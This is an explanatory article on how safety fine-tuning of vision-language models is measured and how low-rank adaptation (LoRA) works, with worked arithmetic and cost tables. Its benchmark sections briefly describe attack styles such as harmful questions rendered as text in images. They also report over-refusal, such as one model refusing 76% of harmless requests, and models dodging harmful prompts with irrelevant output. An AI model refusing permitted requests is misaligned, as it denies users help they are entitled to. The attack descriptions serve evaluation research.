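# Low-rank adaptation and the safety training of vision-language models

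## What is a vision-language model, and how is its safety trained and measured?

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text. A user can give it a photograph and ask a question about it, and the model replies in text. It will also answer requests that could hurt someone unless its developers train it not to. Safety fine-tuning trains the model to decline harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Retraining all of a model's billions of weights takes a lot of computing resources. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs less because it freezes the original weights and trains two small matrices beside each large one. How well LoRA achieves both aims of safety fine-tuning has to be tested, and much of the published evidence comes from a handful of small open models and test sets.

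### From image to answer

One of those models is LLaVA, the Large Language and Vision Assistant. In *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), Liu, Li and colleagues built it by connecting an existing image encoder to the chat model Vicuna with a single new layer. They introduced an improved version, LLaVA-1.5, later that year in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. LLaVA is small and old compared with the commercial models of 2026, but researchers on safety fine-tuning have used it heavily, and *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, still treats its design as a minimal template.

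*MOSSBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a photograph of a girl holding a parrot, with the question whether it is safe to "put it in a cage". Given this example, LLaVA-1.5 first passes the photograph to its visual encoder, CLIP, a network trained on pictures paired with captions. The encoder works on an image of 336 by 336 pixels, divides it into 24 rows of 24 squares, and produces a list of 1,024 numbers for each square. This gives the 576 visual tokens that *Visual Funnel* (2025) reports for the model. A token is the unit that a language model processes; in text it is a word or a piece of one.

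The language model uses a longer list for each of its own tokens, so the projection layer, a small two-layer network, converts every image list to that length. *X-LLaVA* (2024) gives the length as 5,120 for the version with 13 billion parameters. The 576 image tokens then join the tokens of the question in one sequence. This sequence passes through the layers of the language model, of which the version with 7 billion parameters has 32 (*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*, 2026), producing a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the model produces a marker that ends the answer.

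The model produces a refusal in the same way. It declines the question about the cage if words such as "I'm sorry" are the most likely opening, and training determines how likely they are. The basic design has no separate component that inspects requests and blocks them.

### What training changes

A weight matrix is a table of learned numbers. A layer multiplies a list of numbers x by the matrix W and passes on the product Wx, usually with a further simple operation. Most of the 7 billion parameters in a 7B model are entries in such matrices.

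Training adjusts the entries by gradient steps. The training program runs the model on a few examples and computes the loss, a single number that is high when the outputs are far from the desired ones. It then calculates, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. This set of slopes is the gradient. The program moves every trainable weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

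W ← W − η · (gradient of the loss with respect to W)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The original LLaVA was trained at a rate of 0.002 while only the projection layer was being updated, and 0.00002 once the language model was being updated too.

In supervised fine-tuning, each example comes with a target answer. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that answer, and this probability is a product over the answer's tokens x₁ to x_L:

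loss = −Σ log p(xᵢ | image, instruction, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the target answer has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The product is 0.36, and the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the product, is about 1.02. If a few gradient steps raise the first probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.43. The loss includes only the answer's tokens, so the model does not learn to imitate the question.

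Visual instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on images paired with instructions and answers. Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages, keeping the visual encoder frozen in both. They first trained the projection layer alone on 595,000 captioned images, then trained it together with the language model on 158,000 instruction examples. A text-only version of GPT-4 had written those examples from the images' captions and object positions. For LLaVA-1.5, the two stages used 558,000 and 665,000 samples and together took about 26 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

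Safety fine-tuning can reuse this loss with different targets. For a harmful request, the target answer is a refusal, often with a reason, and for a harmless one it is a normal helpful reply. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, trained LLaVA-1.5 this way on their dataset VLGuard, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning, which updates every weight of the language part. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SPA-VL*, instead trained on pairs of answers in which one is preferable to the other.

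### Harmful requests and the two ways to fail

Zong and colleagues divide harmful requests that include images into two cases. In the first, the image itself is harmful, whatever the text, as with a picture that promotes a dubious cure for ringing in the ears. In the second, a harmless image comes with a harmful instruction, as when a user shares an ordinary photograph of a woman watching a musician and asks for personal details about the people in it. This division leaves out requests in which the image and the text are each harmless alone but harmful together. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) includes such pairs in its benchmark, for instance a picture of an elderly person with a text about winning trust, where the risk is fraud.

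A model can fail by answering a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. Some models refused the question about the parrot because they took "it" to mean the girl. When Li and colleagues tested the models of 2024 on 300 harmless requests, the web version of Claude 3 Opus refused 76% of them and GPT-4V refused 2%. Both models have long been superseded.

Each failure has its own rate:

- The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing. The word "attack" covers plain harmful questions as well as elaborate tricks.
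- The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

Suppose a test has 200 harmful and 100 harmless requests. Before safety fine-tuning, a model answers 120 of the harmful requests and refuses 3 of the harmless ones, so its attack success rate is 60% and its over-refusal rate is 3%. After fine-tuning, it answers 8 harmful requests and refuses 27 harmless ones, so the rates are 4% and 27%. Both rates are needed to judge the training, because the large improvement in the first came with many more refusals of harmless requests. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that refuses everything as perfectly harmless and completely useless, and such a model would score 0% and 100% on this test.

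Some answers are neither compliance nor refusal. *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) found that some models misread the text in a picture, or simply described the picture when the user had asked for something harmful. IDEFICS, for example, stayed safe on the test by producing irrelevant text. Such replies lower the attack success rate even though the model has not recognised that the request is harmful. The paper therefore also reports the refusal rate on harmful requests. A model that is safe because it recognises harmful requests should have a low attack success rate and a high refusal rate on them.

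### The test sets

Six test sets recur in the research on LoRA and safety.

| Test set | Input | Contents | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Text | About 500 harmful instructions | Refusal of openly harmful requests; one variant adds wording that presses for compliance |
| XSTest | Text | 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts with similar vocabulary | Whether the model can tell the two apart |
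| FigStep | Image and text | 500 harmful questions on ten topics, shown as writing in an image | Whether refusal carries over from typed words to pictured ones |
| MM-SafetyBench | Image and text | 1,680 questions in 13 scenarios, 5,040 image-text pairs | Whether a picture related to a harmful request makes the model answer it |
| VLGuard test set | Image and text | 558 harmless images, each with a harmless and a harmful instruction, and 442 harmful images | Both kinds of harmful request, and helpfulness |
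| MOSSBench | Image and text | 300 harmless requests that look risky | Over-refusal when images are present |

The harmful prompts in XSTest are minimal edits of the harmless ones. For example, "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". MOSSBench does something similar with pictures. A third of its items contain an alarming but irrelevant object, such as a dinosaur sculpture, a third show harm in order to condemn it, and a third have a sinister but unlikely interpretation. Whether these items are harmless is partly a matter of opinion. For 9% of them, most of the five reviewers thought an AI could not answer without providing harmful content.

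Averages on MM-SafetyBench need particular care because they combine scenarios with very different attack success rates. When Liu and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5-7B the questions without images, the rate was 92% for financial advice and 5% for illegal activity, with an overall average of 41%. For legal, financial and health questions, an answer counts as unsafe unless the model says that it lacks certification and adds a warning. Shi and colleagues doubted the quality of the items and kept only the 430 pairs in which image and text together clearly conveyed the dangerous intent.

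Zong and colleagues report the share of harmless XSTest prompts that a model answers, so their 91.2% for LLaVA-1.5-7B means an over-refusal rate of 8.8%. The VLGuard test set has 442 harmful images, so a reported rate of 0.23% corresponds to a single answer.

### How answers are scored, and why papers disagree

The simplest scoring method is a program that looks for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". It is fast and repeatable but makes obvious mistakes. When GPT-4 was asked how to dispose of a dead hamster, it began with condolences, and the program counted the answer as a refusal. Röttger and colleagues scored the same GPT-4 answers to their 250 harmless prompts in three ways. Human annotators found full or partial refusals in 8.4% of cases, phrase matching found 13.2%, and GPT-4 as a judge found 6.4%. Partial refusals cause much of the difficulty. A model may warn that killing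 time is unsafe and then suggest ways to pass the time at an airport, and a scorer with only two verdicts must count that answer as either a refusal or full compliance.

A classifier is a model trained to label text. Meta's Llama Guard, a common choice, labels a response as safe or unsafe. On the harmful half of XSTest, Zong and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 26.5% for LLaVA-1.5-7B with phrase matching and 11.0% with Llama Guard. The rates differ partly because phrase matching counts every answer that lacks a refusal phrase, while Llama Guard counts only text that it labels unsafe. Errors also contribute to the gap, such as Llama Guard labeling as safe a glowing fake product review that a user had requested. For this reason, Zong and colleagues kept phrase matching as their main method.

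Researchers can also prompt a strong general model to judge answers. Zong and colleagues found that GPT-4 and a human reader gave the same verdict on 81 of 100 answers, which is adequate for comparing two models whose scores differ by fifty points but poor when they differ by five. Some judges do not produce a rate. For the harm score in SPA-VL, GPT-4V compares a trained model's answers with those of the original model, so the score cannot be compared with another paper's attack success rate.

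Human judgment remains the standard, at least for deciding whether a model refused. Pairs of annotators agreed on 94% to 98% of the XSTest answers, depending on the model. Judging whether an answer could do harm is harder. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues point out in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) that an annotator who can program can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country.

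Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity, with the same definition of success, the same kind of requests and the same conditions, including the number of tries per request. They find well-cited studies of attacks on AI systems that compare mismatched rates, which is like comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another. The scoring must also measure what it is meant to measure, and a larger sample does not correct a scorer's systematic errors.

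The measured success rate of an attack can depend heavily on the scorer. Wan and colleagues tested this on text-only models by applying eight automated scorers from earlier papers to the same answers. For 520 answers by Llama-3 to one type of attack, a classifier from the benchmark HarmBench gave a success rate of 1.9%, OpenAI's moderation tool gave 7.7% and a human annotator gave 5.0%. Llama-3 looked safer than Llama-2 under the HarmBench classifier but less safe under OpenAI's tool. With a judge that rated harm from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3% when only a 5 counted. The human labels came from one person, so they aren't a definitive reference either.

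In the same experiment, a second type of attack was far more successful than the first under all eight scorers, by margins of 58 to 91 points. A drop from 90% to nearly zero within one paper is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of the scorer, but a gap of three or four points between two papers may be entirely due to differences in scoring.

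## How does low-rank adaptation work?

Full fine-tuning repeatedly applies gradient steps to every entry of a weight matrix. This changes the matrix from W₀ to W₀ + ΔW, where ΔW is the sum of all the steps and has as many entries as W₀. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed keeping W₀ fixed and building ΔW from two much smaller matrices. They worked with text-only models, the largest being GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, but the method suits any layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, including those in a vision-language model.

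### Two small matrices beside a large one

Suppose W₀ has d rows and k columns, so that it turns a list x of k numbers into a list of d numbers. LoRA adds a matrix A with r rows and k columns, and a matrix B with d rows and r columns. The rank r is a small number that the developer chooses, such as 8. The output h of the layer becomes

h = W₀x + (α/r)BAx

The layer computes the added term from right to left. A reduces the k numbers of x to r numbers, and B expands those to d numbers. The layer then multiplies the result by the scaling factor α/r, a constant that the developer also sets, and adds the product to the output of the frozen matrix. Training changes only A and B.

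*The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (2024) explains that BAx is a weighted sum of the columns of B, with the weights given by Ax. With rank 8, B has eight columns, so at any point in training the adapter can move the layer's output in only eight independent directions. A determines how far the output moves in each direction for a given input.

A tiny case shows the arithmetic. Let W₀ be the 3×3 identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged. Let r = 1, B = (0.5, 0, −0.5)ᵀ, A = (1, 2, 0) and the scaling factor be 1. (The ᵀ swaps rows and columns, so B is a column.) For the input x = (1, 1, 1):

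- The frozen matrix gives W₀x = (1, 1, 1).
- A gives Ax = 1 + 2 + 0 = 3.
- B turns this into 3 × (0.5, 0, −0.5) = (1.5, 0, −1.5).
- The sum is h = (2.5, 1, −0.5).

Here LoRA trains six numbers instead of nine, which is a small saving. The saving is much larger at realistic sizes, because A and B together have r(d + k) entries while W₀ has d × k. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, A and B have 32,768 entries each, so LoRA trains 65,536 numbers, or one for every 256 weights in the original. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the language model LLaMA2-7B, in which a matrix of 11,008 by 4,096 has about 45 million weights and a rank-4 adapter for it has 60,416.

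### The first training steps

Hu and colleagues start with random numbers in A and zeros in B. The product BA is then zero, so h equals W₀x and the model gives the same answers as the original model. Safety fine-tuning with LoRA therefore starts from the original model's behaviour.

What happens next depends on the gradients of A and B. Let G be the gradient of the loss for the full matrix W = W₀ + (α/r)BA. This is the same G that full fine-tuning would use for its own step. *Rethinking Adapter Placement* (2026) derives the two gradients by following small changes. If B changes by a small amount dB, then W changes by (α/r)dB·A, since W₀ is fixed. To find the change in the loss, multiply each entry of G by the matching entry of that change and add up the products. Rearranging this sum so that dB stands alone gives the gradient for B, and the same procedure works for A:

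gradient for B = (α/r) G Aᵀ

gradient for A = (α/r) Bᵀ G

The gradient formula for each matrix contains the other matrix. Since B starts at zero, the gradient for A is zero and A does not change on the first step. B does change, because A starts with random values. If both matrices started at zero, both gradients would be zero and plain gradient descent would never change either one, as *LARC* (2026) points out. Some developers instead start with B random and A at zero, which also leaves the model unchanged at first.

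In the small example above, suppose training starts from A = (1, 2, 0) and B = 0. Suppose also that, for the input (1, 1, 1), the slopes of the loss with respect to the three outputs are (−1, 0, 1), so the loss would fall if the first output rose and the third dropped. Multiplying each slope by the input gives the rows of G, which are (−1, −1, −1), (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1). The gradient for B is GAᵀ = (−3, 0, 3)ᵀ. With a learning rate of 1/6, B moves from zero to (0.5, 0, −0.5)ᵀ, the value used earlier, and the output moves from (1, 1, 1) to (2.5, 1, −0.5). If the slopes are the same on the next step, the gradient for A is now BᵀG = (−1, −1, −1), and each entry of A rises by 1/6.

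In the first step, full fine-tuning would have added 1/6 to every entry in the first row of W and subtracted 1/6 from every entry in the third. LoRA instead added (0.5, 1, 0) to the first row and subtracted the same from the third. Both changes raise the first output and lower the third, but LoRA's change doesn't use the third input, because A happened to start with a zero there.

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, give the general form. With learning rate η and plain gradient descent, the first step of full fine-tuning changes W by −ηG, while LoRA's first step changes it by

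−η (α/r)² G AᵀA

The product AᵀA keeps the part of the gradient that lies in r random directions and discards the rest. Its average over many random draws of A is proportional to the identity matrix, so the expected first step points in the same direction as the full gradient, although the step from any single draw does not. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the adapter as a gradient compressor for this reason.

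The imbalance between the two matrices continues after the first step. While B is small, changes to A have hardly any effect on the product BA. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 post by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, notes that the effective learning rate therefore rises during training as B grows. In their full runs, B ended up with a larger top singular value than A. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) analyzes wide models at high rank. In that analysis, changes to A contribute almost nothing, and the adapter behaves like a fixed random projection followed by a trained B.

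The matrix B usually starts at zero, which makes the gradient of A zero at the start of training. Scoring adapter weights by their gradients at that point can therefore mislead researchers about which weights matter. As *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting* (2026) points out, every entry of A will get a score of zero.

### Merging and swapping

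Once training is over, the developer can compute

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

and store the result in place of W₀. In the small example, W has the rows (1.5, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (−0.5, −1, 1), and multiplying it by (1, 1, 1) gives (2.5, 1, −0.5) as before. The merged matrix has the same shape as W₀, so the model performs the same number of operations per token as the original and answers just as fast.

Subtracting (α/r)BA from the merged weights recovers W₀, and adding the product of another pair, B′ and A′, switches the model to a different adapter. One adapter for GPT-3 took up 35 megabytes, while the model took up 350 gigabytes.

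A merged model can apply only one adapter at a time, which is awkward for a service whose customers each have their own. The service can instead leave W₀ unmerged and compute the extra term separately for each request, which takes a little more computation per token. Thinking Machines notes that common serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang keep many adapters in memory and process requests for different adapters in one batch.

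### What rank means, and why a small one might be enough

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of pieces. Each piece takes the input's component along one direction, scales it by a number called the singular value, and produces an output along another direction. The rank is the number of singular values that are not zero.

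In the small example, every output of BA is a multiple of (0.5, 0, −0.5). BA therefore has rank 1, and its only nonzero singular value is about 1.58. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix can have up to 4,096 nonzero singular values, but a rank-8 update to it can have at most eight. This limit applies only to the update, so the merged matrix can still have full rank.

The idea that eight directions out of 4,096 might be enough to teach a model something came from Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They froze a model's original weights and trained a short list of numbers, which a fixed random projection converted into changes to all the weights. They looked for the shortest list that reached 90% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning. For RoBERTa-Large, a model with 355 million parameters, 207 numbers were enough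 for judging whether two sentences are paraphrases, and 774 for judging whether two questions mean the same. Larger models and models with more pre-training tended to need fewer numbers.

Hu and colleagues took this result as a hint that ΔW could also have a low rank. The result doesn't establish that, because the 207 numbers describe a change to the whole model at once, whereas rank limits each matrix separately. Even at rank 1, adapting two matrices in each layer of GPT-3 meant training 4.7 million parameters. Training the 207 numbers also achieved only 90% of the full accuracy.

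*LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* tested the hypothesis that fine-tuning changes a model's weights in a low-rank way by training adapters of several ranks for GPT-3 on two tasks. WikiSQL requires the model to turn a question into a database query, and MultiNLI requires it to decide how two sentences relate logically. The adapters were only in the attention layers, which pass information between tokens. Each attention layer has four large matrices, called query, key, value and output.

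| Task | Matrices adapted | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 4 | r = 8 | r = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiSQL (accuracy, %) | Query | 68.8 | 69.6 | 70.5 | 70.4 | 70.0 |
| | Query and value | 73.4 | 73.3 | 73.7 | 73.8 | 73.5 |
| | All four | 74.1 | 73.7 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 73.9 |
| MultiNLI (accuracy, %) | Query | 90.7 | 90.9 | 91.1 | 90.7 | 90.7 |
| | Query and value | 91.3 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 91.6 | 91.4 |
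| | All four | 91.2 | 91.7 | 91.7 | 91.5 | 91.4 |

When two or four matrices were adapted, WikiSQL scores from rank 1 to rank 64 differed by no more than the variation between runs, which is about half a point. Which matrices were adapted mattered more than the rank. Rank 1 on all four matrices beat rank 64 on the query matrix alone by four points, while training a sixteenth as many parameters.

To find out why, Hu and colleagues compared the A matrices learned at rank 8 and rank 64. They sorted the directions in each matrix by singular value and measured the overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. In the 48th of GPT-3's 96 layers, the two matrices largely shared the strongest direction, with an overlap above 0.5, but not the others. Two rank-64 runs with different random seeds also shared some leading directions, while two random matrices shared none. They concluded that the top directions contain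 most of what the task needs and that the others may be mostly noise.

The smaller GPT-2 Medium needed a slightly higher rank. On a task of writing restaurant descriptions from data, its validation loss fell from 1.23 at rank 1 to 1.16 at rank 16, then stayed level up to rank 512. The paper also cautions that a small rank may not work for every task or dataset, and that retraining the whole model could certainly do better than a small rank if the new task were in a different language from the pre-training text.

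These experiments used models that are now several generations old, and the GPT-3 tasks were narrow and did not involve refusing requests. They showed that a low-rank update can be enough, but not that full fine-tuning naturally produces one. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the two kinds of update in RoBERTa-base, whose matrices can have a rank of at most 768. They measured effective rank, which accounts for how evenly the singular values are spread. After training on MultiNLI, the updates from full fine-tuning had an effective rank above 400. LoRA at rank 1 changed the weights differently but was nearly as accurate, at 86.8% compared with 87.5% for full fine-tuning.

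### Why the update is divided by the rank

Hu and colleagues divided by r so that a developer who changes the rank would have less need to find a new learning rate. Thinking Machines explains why this works, at least early in training. The product BA is a sum of r pieces, each made from one column of B and the matching row of A. The rows of A start as random draws from the same distribution, whatever the rank. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales gradients so that each weight moves by about the learning rate per step. The first change to a column of B therefore depends on G and the matching row of A, but not on r. All the pieces have the same expected value, so dividing their sum by r gives an average whose expected value is the same at any rank.

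In their experiments, the learning curves for different ranks were at first so close that the researchers suspected a bug. The curves separated later in training, but the best learning rate still differed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512. The optimiser matters here because under plain gradient descent the scaling factor enters the first step twice, as the formula from Shuttleworth and colleagues shows, and the expected step shrinks in proportion to 1/r.

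Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a simplified version of Adam. They also worked out that without the division, when the multiplier in front of BA stays constant, the best learning rate falls with the square root of the rank, so quadrupling the rank halves the best learning rate. Many developers unintentionally fix the multiplier at 1 or 2 by setting α equal to r or 2r. If they then compare ranks at a single learning rate, the results partly reflect differences in step size.

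Kalajdzievski (2023), in *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA*, showed that dividing by r makes the gradients collapse as r grows, and that only division by √r keeps the adapter's outputs and gradients at a steady size. He fine-tuned Llama 2 on 20,000 instruction examples at ranks from 4 to 2,048. All ranks ended at about the same loss with division by r, but higher ranks did better with division by √r. Division by r may therefore explain why rank 64 showed no advantage in the GPT-3 table.

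The objection is serious, but his experiment doesn't establish how much the scaling harms training in practice. He ran the comparison at one default learning rate and tried other rates only for rank 4. When Thinking Machines tuned the learning rate at every rank, higher ranks reached a lower loss on large datasets, even with division by r.

Researchers also disagree about α. Hu and colleagues considered tuning it roughly equivalent to tuning the learning rate, so they set it to the first rank they tried and left it there. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) reports that the two are not interchangeable. In tests on Llama 3 models, raising α lowered the loss further than raising the learning rate could. At learning rates suited to full fine-tuning, the best α was 256 or more and grew with the square root of the rank. Thinking Machines used α = 32 and could not improve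 on it.

A calculation in the Thinking Machines post resolves part of the conflict. Under Adam, quadrupling α has the same effect as doubling both the learning rate and the initial values in A. Raising the learning rate without scaling A makes A drift from its random initial values sooner. Hu and colleagues had already noted that the equivalence holds if the initialisation is scaled to match.

### Other ways to train a few parameters

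LoRA was not the first method of parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues compared it with three others on GPT-3:

- Adapter layers are small two-layer networks that sit between the existing layers. In spite of the name, they differ from LoRA's adapters, which run alongside a matrix and can merge into it.
- Prefix tuning adds artificial tokens to the prompt and trains the numbers that represent them, either at the input only or after every layer.
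- Bias-only tuning, or BitFit, trains only the bias terms, the constants that many layers add to their outputs.

The third task in the comparison, SAMSum, is to summarise chat conversations. Its score measures the word overlap between the model's summary and one written by a person.

| Method | Trained parameters | WikiSQL (%) | MultiNLI (%) | SAMSum (ROUGE-1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 175 billion | 73.8 | 89.5 | 52.0 |
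| Bias-only tuning | 14.2 million | 71.3 | 91.0 | 51.3 |
| Prefix tuning, input only | 3.2 million | 63.1 | 88.6 | 48.3 |
| Prefix tuning, every layer | 20.2 million | 70.1 | 89.5 | 50.8 |
| Adapter layers | 7.1 million | 71.9 | 89.8 | 53.0 |
| Adapter layers | 40.1 million | 73.2 | 91.5 | 53.2 |
| LoRA | 4.7 million | 73.4 | 91.7 | 53.8 |
| LoRA | 37.7 million | 74.0 | 91.6 | 53.4 |

Prefix tuning did worst, and adding more artificial tokens before the prompt did not reliably improve it. On WikiSQL, the input-only version fell from 63.1% with 256 tokens to 55.9% with 512. The tokens also take up room that the prompt could use. With only 100 training examples for MultiNLI, this version scored 37.6%, barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing, while LoRA scored 63.8% and full fine-tuning 60.2%.

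Speed is a better reason than accuracy to prefer LoRA to large adapter layers, which came within a point of LoRA on every task. Adapter layers must run after the layer before them and cannot be merged into the existing weights, so they add delay. In GPT-2 Medium, they slowed the processing of a single short request by 21% to 30%, depending on the design, but slowed a batch of 32 longer requests by only 2% to 3%.

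### Later variants

Researchers have since proposed dozens of changes to LoRA, and four come up often. QLoRA stores the frozen weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. Kalajdzievski's rank-stabilised LoRA scales the update by α/√r instead of α/r. LoRA+ gives B a higher learning rate than A. PiSSA initialises A and B from the singular directions of W₀ with the largest singular values and freezes the rest of the matrix, so both A and B receive a gradient from the first step.

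Claims that a variant beats plain LoRA need some caution. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) reviewed 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that fewer than 30% had tuned the learning rate. They then tuned plain LoRA and nine variants, including PiSSA, on models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters. The ten methods' best results were within one or two percentage points of each other, though at quite different learning rates. In one comparison, the best rates for PiSSA and plain LoRA differed by a factor of ten, so a test at a single shared rate could have made either look better. In more than 3,000 experiments with 20 variants, He and colleagues likewise found that well-tuned plain LoRA matched or beat most of them.

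## Why is LoRA cheap, and when does it match full fine-tuning?

During training, a program keeps several extra numbers in memory for every weight it updates. LoRA uses less memory than full fine-tuning mainly because it updates few weights. It saves less computation than memory, and sometimes saves no time. Whether the resulting model is as good as a fully fine-tuned one depends on the amount of data, which layers have adapters, and the learning rate.

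### What training keeps in memory

Take a language part with 7 billion parameters, like that of LLaVA-1.5, with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. Each layer has four attention matrices of 4,096 by 4,096. It also has a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately and has three matrices measuring 4,096 by 11,008 or the reverse. Since A and B together have r(d + k) entries, a layer needs

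4 × (4,096 + 4,096) + 3 × (4,096 + 11,008) = 78,080

trained parameters per unit of rank. Over 32 layers this comes to about 2.5 million, which means 20 million at rank 8 and 320 million at rank 128, or 0.3% and 4.6% of the model.

For each trained weight, the program stores the weight itself, its gradient and two running averages that the optimiser Adam uses to set the step size. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, assume 32-bit numbers for all four, which makes 16 bytes per trained weight. A frozen weight has no gradient or running averages, and they store it in the 16-bit format bfloat16, which takes two bytes. The same assumptions give these totals for the model above:

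| Stored item | Bytes each | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 8 | LoRA, rank 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | 2 | none | 14 GB | 14 GB |
| Trained weights | 4 | 28 GB | 0.08 GB | 1.3 GB |
| Gradients | 4 | 28 GB | 0.08 GB | 1.3 GB |
| Adam's two averages | 8 | 56 GB | 0.16 GB | 2.6 GB |
| Total | | 112 GB | 14.3 GB | 19.1 GB |

LoRA still needs memory for the frozen weights, which make up most of its total at either rank. Part of the difference from full fine-tuning comes from the number formats, since the LoRA totals would be 14 GB higher if the frozen weights were stored at 32 bits.

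Full fine-tuning of a 7B model needs more than the 80 GB of memory on an A100 or H100 GPU, while LoRA needs only one such GPU. Splitting the weights, gradients and averages across eight GPUs brings full fine-tuning down to 14 GB per GPU, so LoRA matters less at this size for a developer who has eight. For a 70B model on eight GPUs, Biderman and colleagues calculate 140 GB per GPU for full fine-tuning and 18.9 GB for LoRA.

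The table leaves out activations, the intermediate results that the program keeps from the forward pass to compute gradients. LoRA does little to reduce the memory they take. The gradient of A depends on the input x to the adapted matrix, so the program must keep x for every such matrix, even though the matrix itself is frozen. In the model above, these inputs total 23,296 numbers per token in each layer, or about 1.5 MB per token over all 32 layers at two bytes each. The 576 tokens of a single LLaVA-1.5 image therefore need about 0.86 GB, not counting any text. With 16 images on one GPU, these inputs take up almost as much memory as the frozen weights. The program can discard activations and recompute them later, but this makes training slower with both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

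Measured savings are therefore smaller than you would expect from the table. Biderman and colleagues found that, on eight H100s, LoRA cut peak memory by about 40% when each gradient step used a small batch of examples, but by only about 15% with larger batches. Chen and colleagues found that full fine-tuning of an 8B model used more than twice as much memory as LoRA at rank 256. In *RL Learning with LoRA*, the developer kalomaze could fit four sequences of 4,096 tokens at a time on the training GPU with LoRA, but only one with full fine-tuning.

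Stored checkpoints shrink the most. At two bytes per number, the rank-8 adapter takes up 40 MB and the rank-128 adapter 640 MB, while each fully fine-tuned copy takes up 14 GB. In 2021, Hu and colleagues used LoRA to reduce the memory for training GPT-3 from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. Their adapters took up 35 MB each, compared with 350 GB for a full checkpoint, so a hundred customised versions would need about 354 GB of storage, including the shared base model, instead of 35 TB.

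### Fewer operations, but not always less time

Thinking Machines counts the operations for one token and one matrix W with N rows and N columns. Full fine-tuning has three steps, each with N² multiply-adds:

- The forward pass computes Wx.
- The backward pass computes how the loss depends on x, which the earlier layers need.
- The backward pass also computes how the loss depends on W.

LoRA skips the last step because W is frozen. It must carry out all three steps for A and B, but these have only Nr entries each, which adds 6Nr operations. The ratio of LoRA's operations to those of full fine-tuning is

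(2N² + 6Nr) / 3N² = 2/3 + 2r/N

For N = 4,096, LoRA needs 67% of the operations of full fine-tuning at rank 8 and 73% at rank 128. The saving disappears at a rank of about 683. These figures exclude attention's comparisons between tokens, which LoRA does not reduce and which grow quickly in number with sequence length.

LoRA requires fewer operations than full fine-tuning, but it isn't always faster. Hu and colleagues processed 43.1 tokens per second per GPU with LoRA on GPT-3 and 32.5 with full fine-tuning, so LoRA took about a quarter less time. Biderman and colleagues, using a standard software library on newer GPUs, found LoRA about 15% slower. *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think* (2025) also reports that LoRA took longer in some cases on an A100, with batches of four sequences of 512 or 1,024 tokens.

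*LoRAFusion* (2025) traces the delay to memory traffic. Multiplying by a thin matrix takes few operations for each number the GPU fetches from memory, so the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. Adding LoRA to a frozen layer slowed its forward pass by about 40% and its backward pass by about 36%, and rank 32 was hardly slower than rank 16. The baseline is the frozen layer alone, so this doesn't mean LoRA is 40% slower than full fine-tuning. Better software can recover some of the lost time, but today LoRA saves memory more reliably than it saves time.

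### The case for parity

*LoRA Without Regret*, from Thinking Machines, tests when LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512, trying a range of learning rates in every condition. For supervised training they used Tulu3, an instruction dataset, and OpenThoughts3, a reasoning dataset. They compared loss rather than scores on generated answers because loss is less noisy.

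High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning had nearly the same learning curves. Lower-rank runs followed the same curve at first and then fell behind, and the lower the rank, the earlier this happened. The researchers explain this as a small adapter running out of capacity. They roughly estimate that a network can store 2 bits per parameter, while memorising a dataset takes at most about 1 bit per token.

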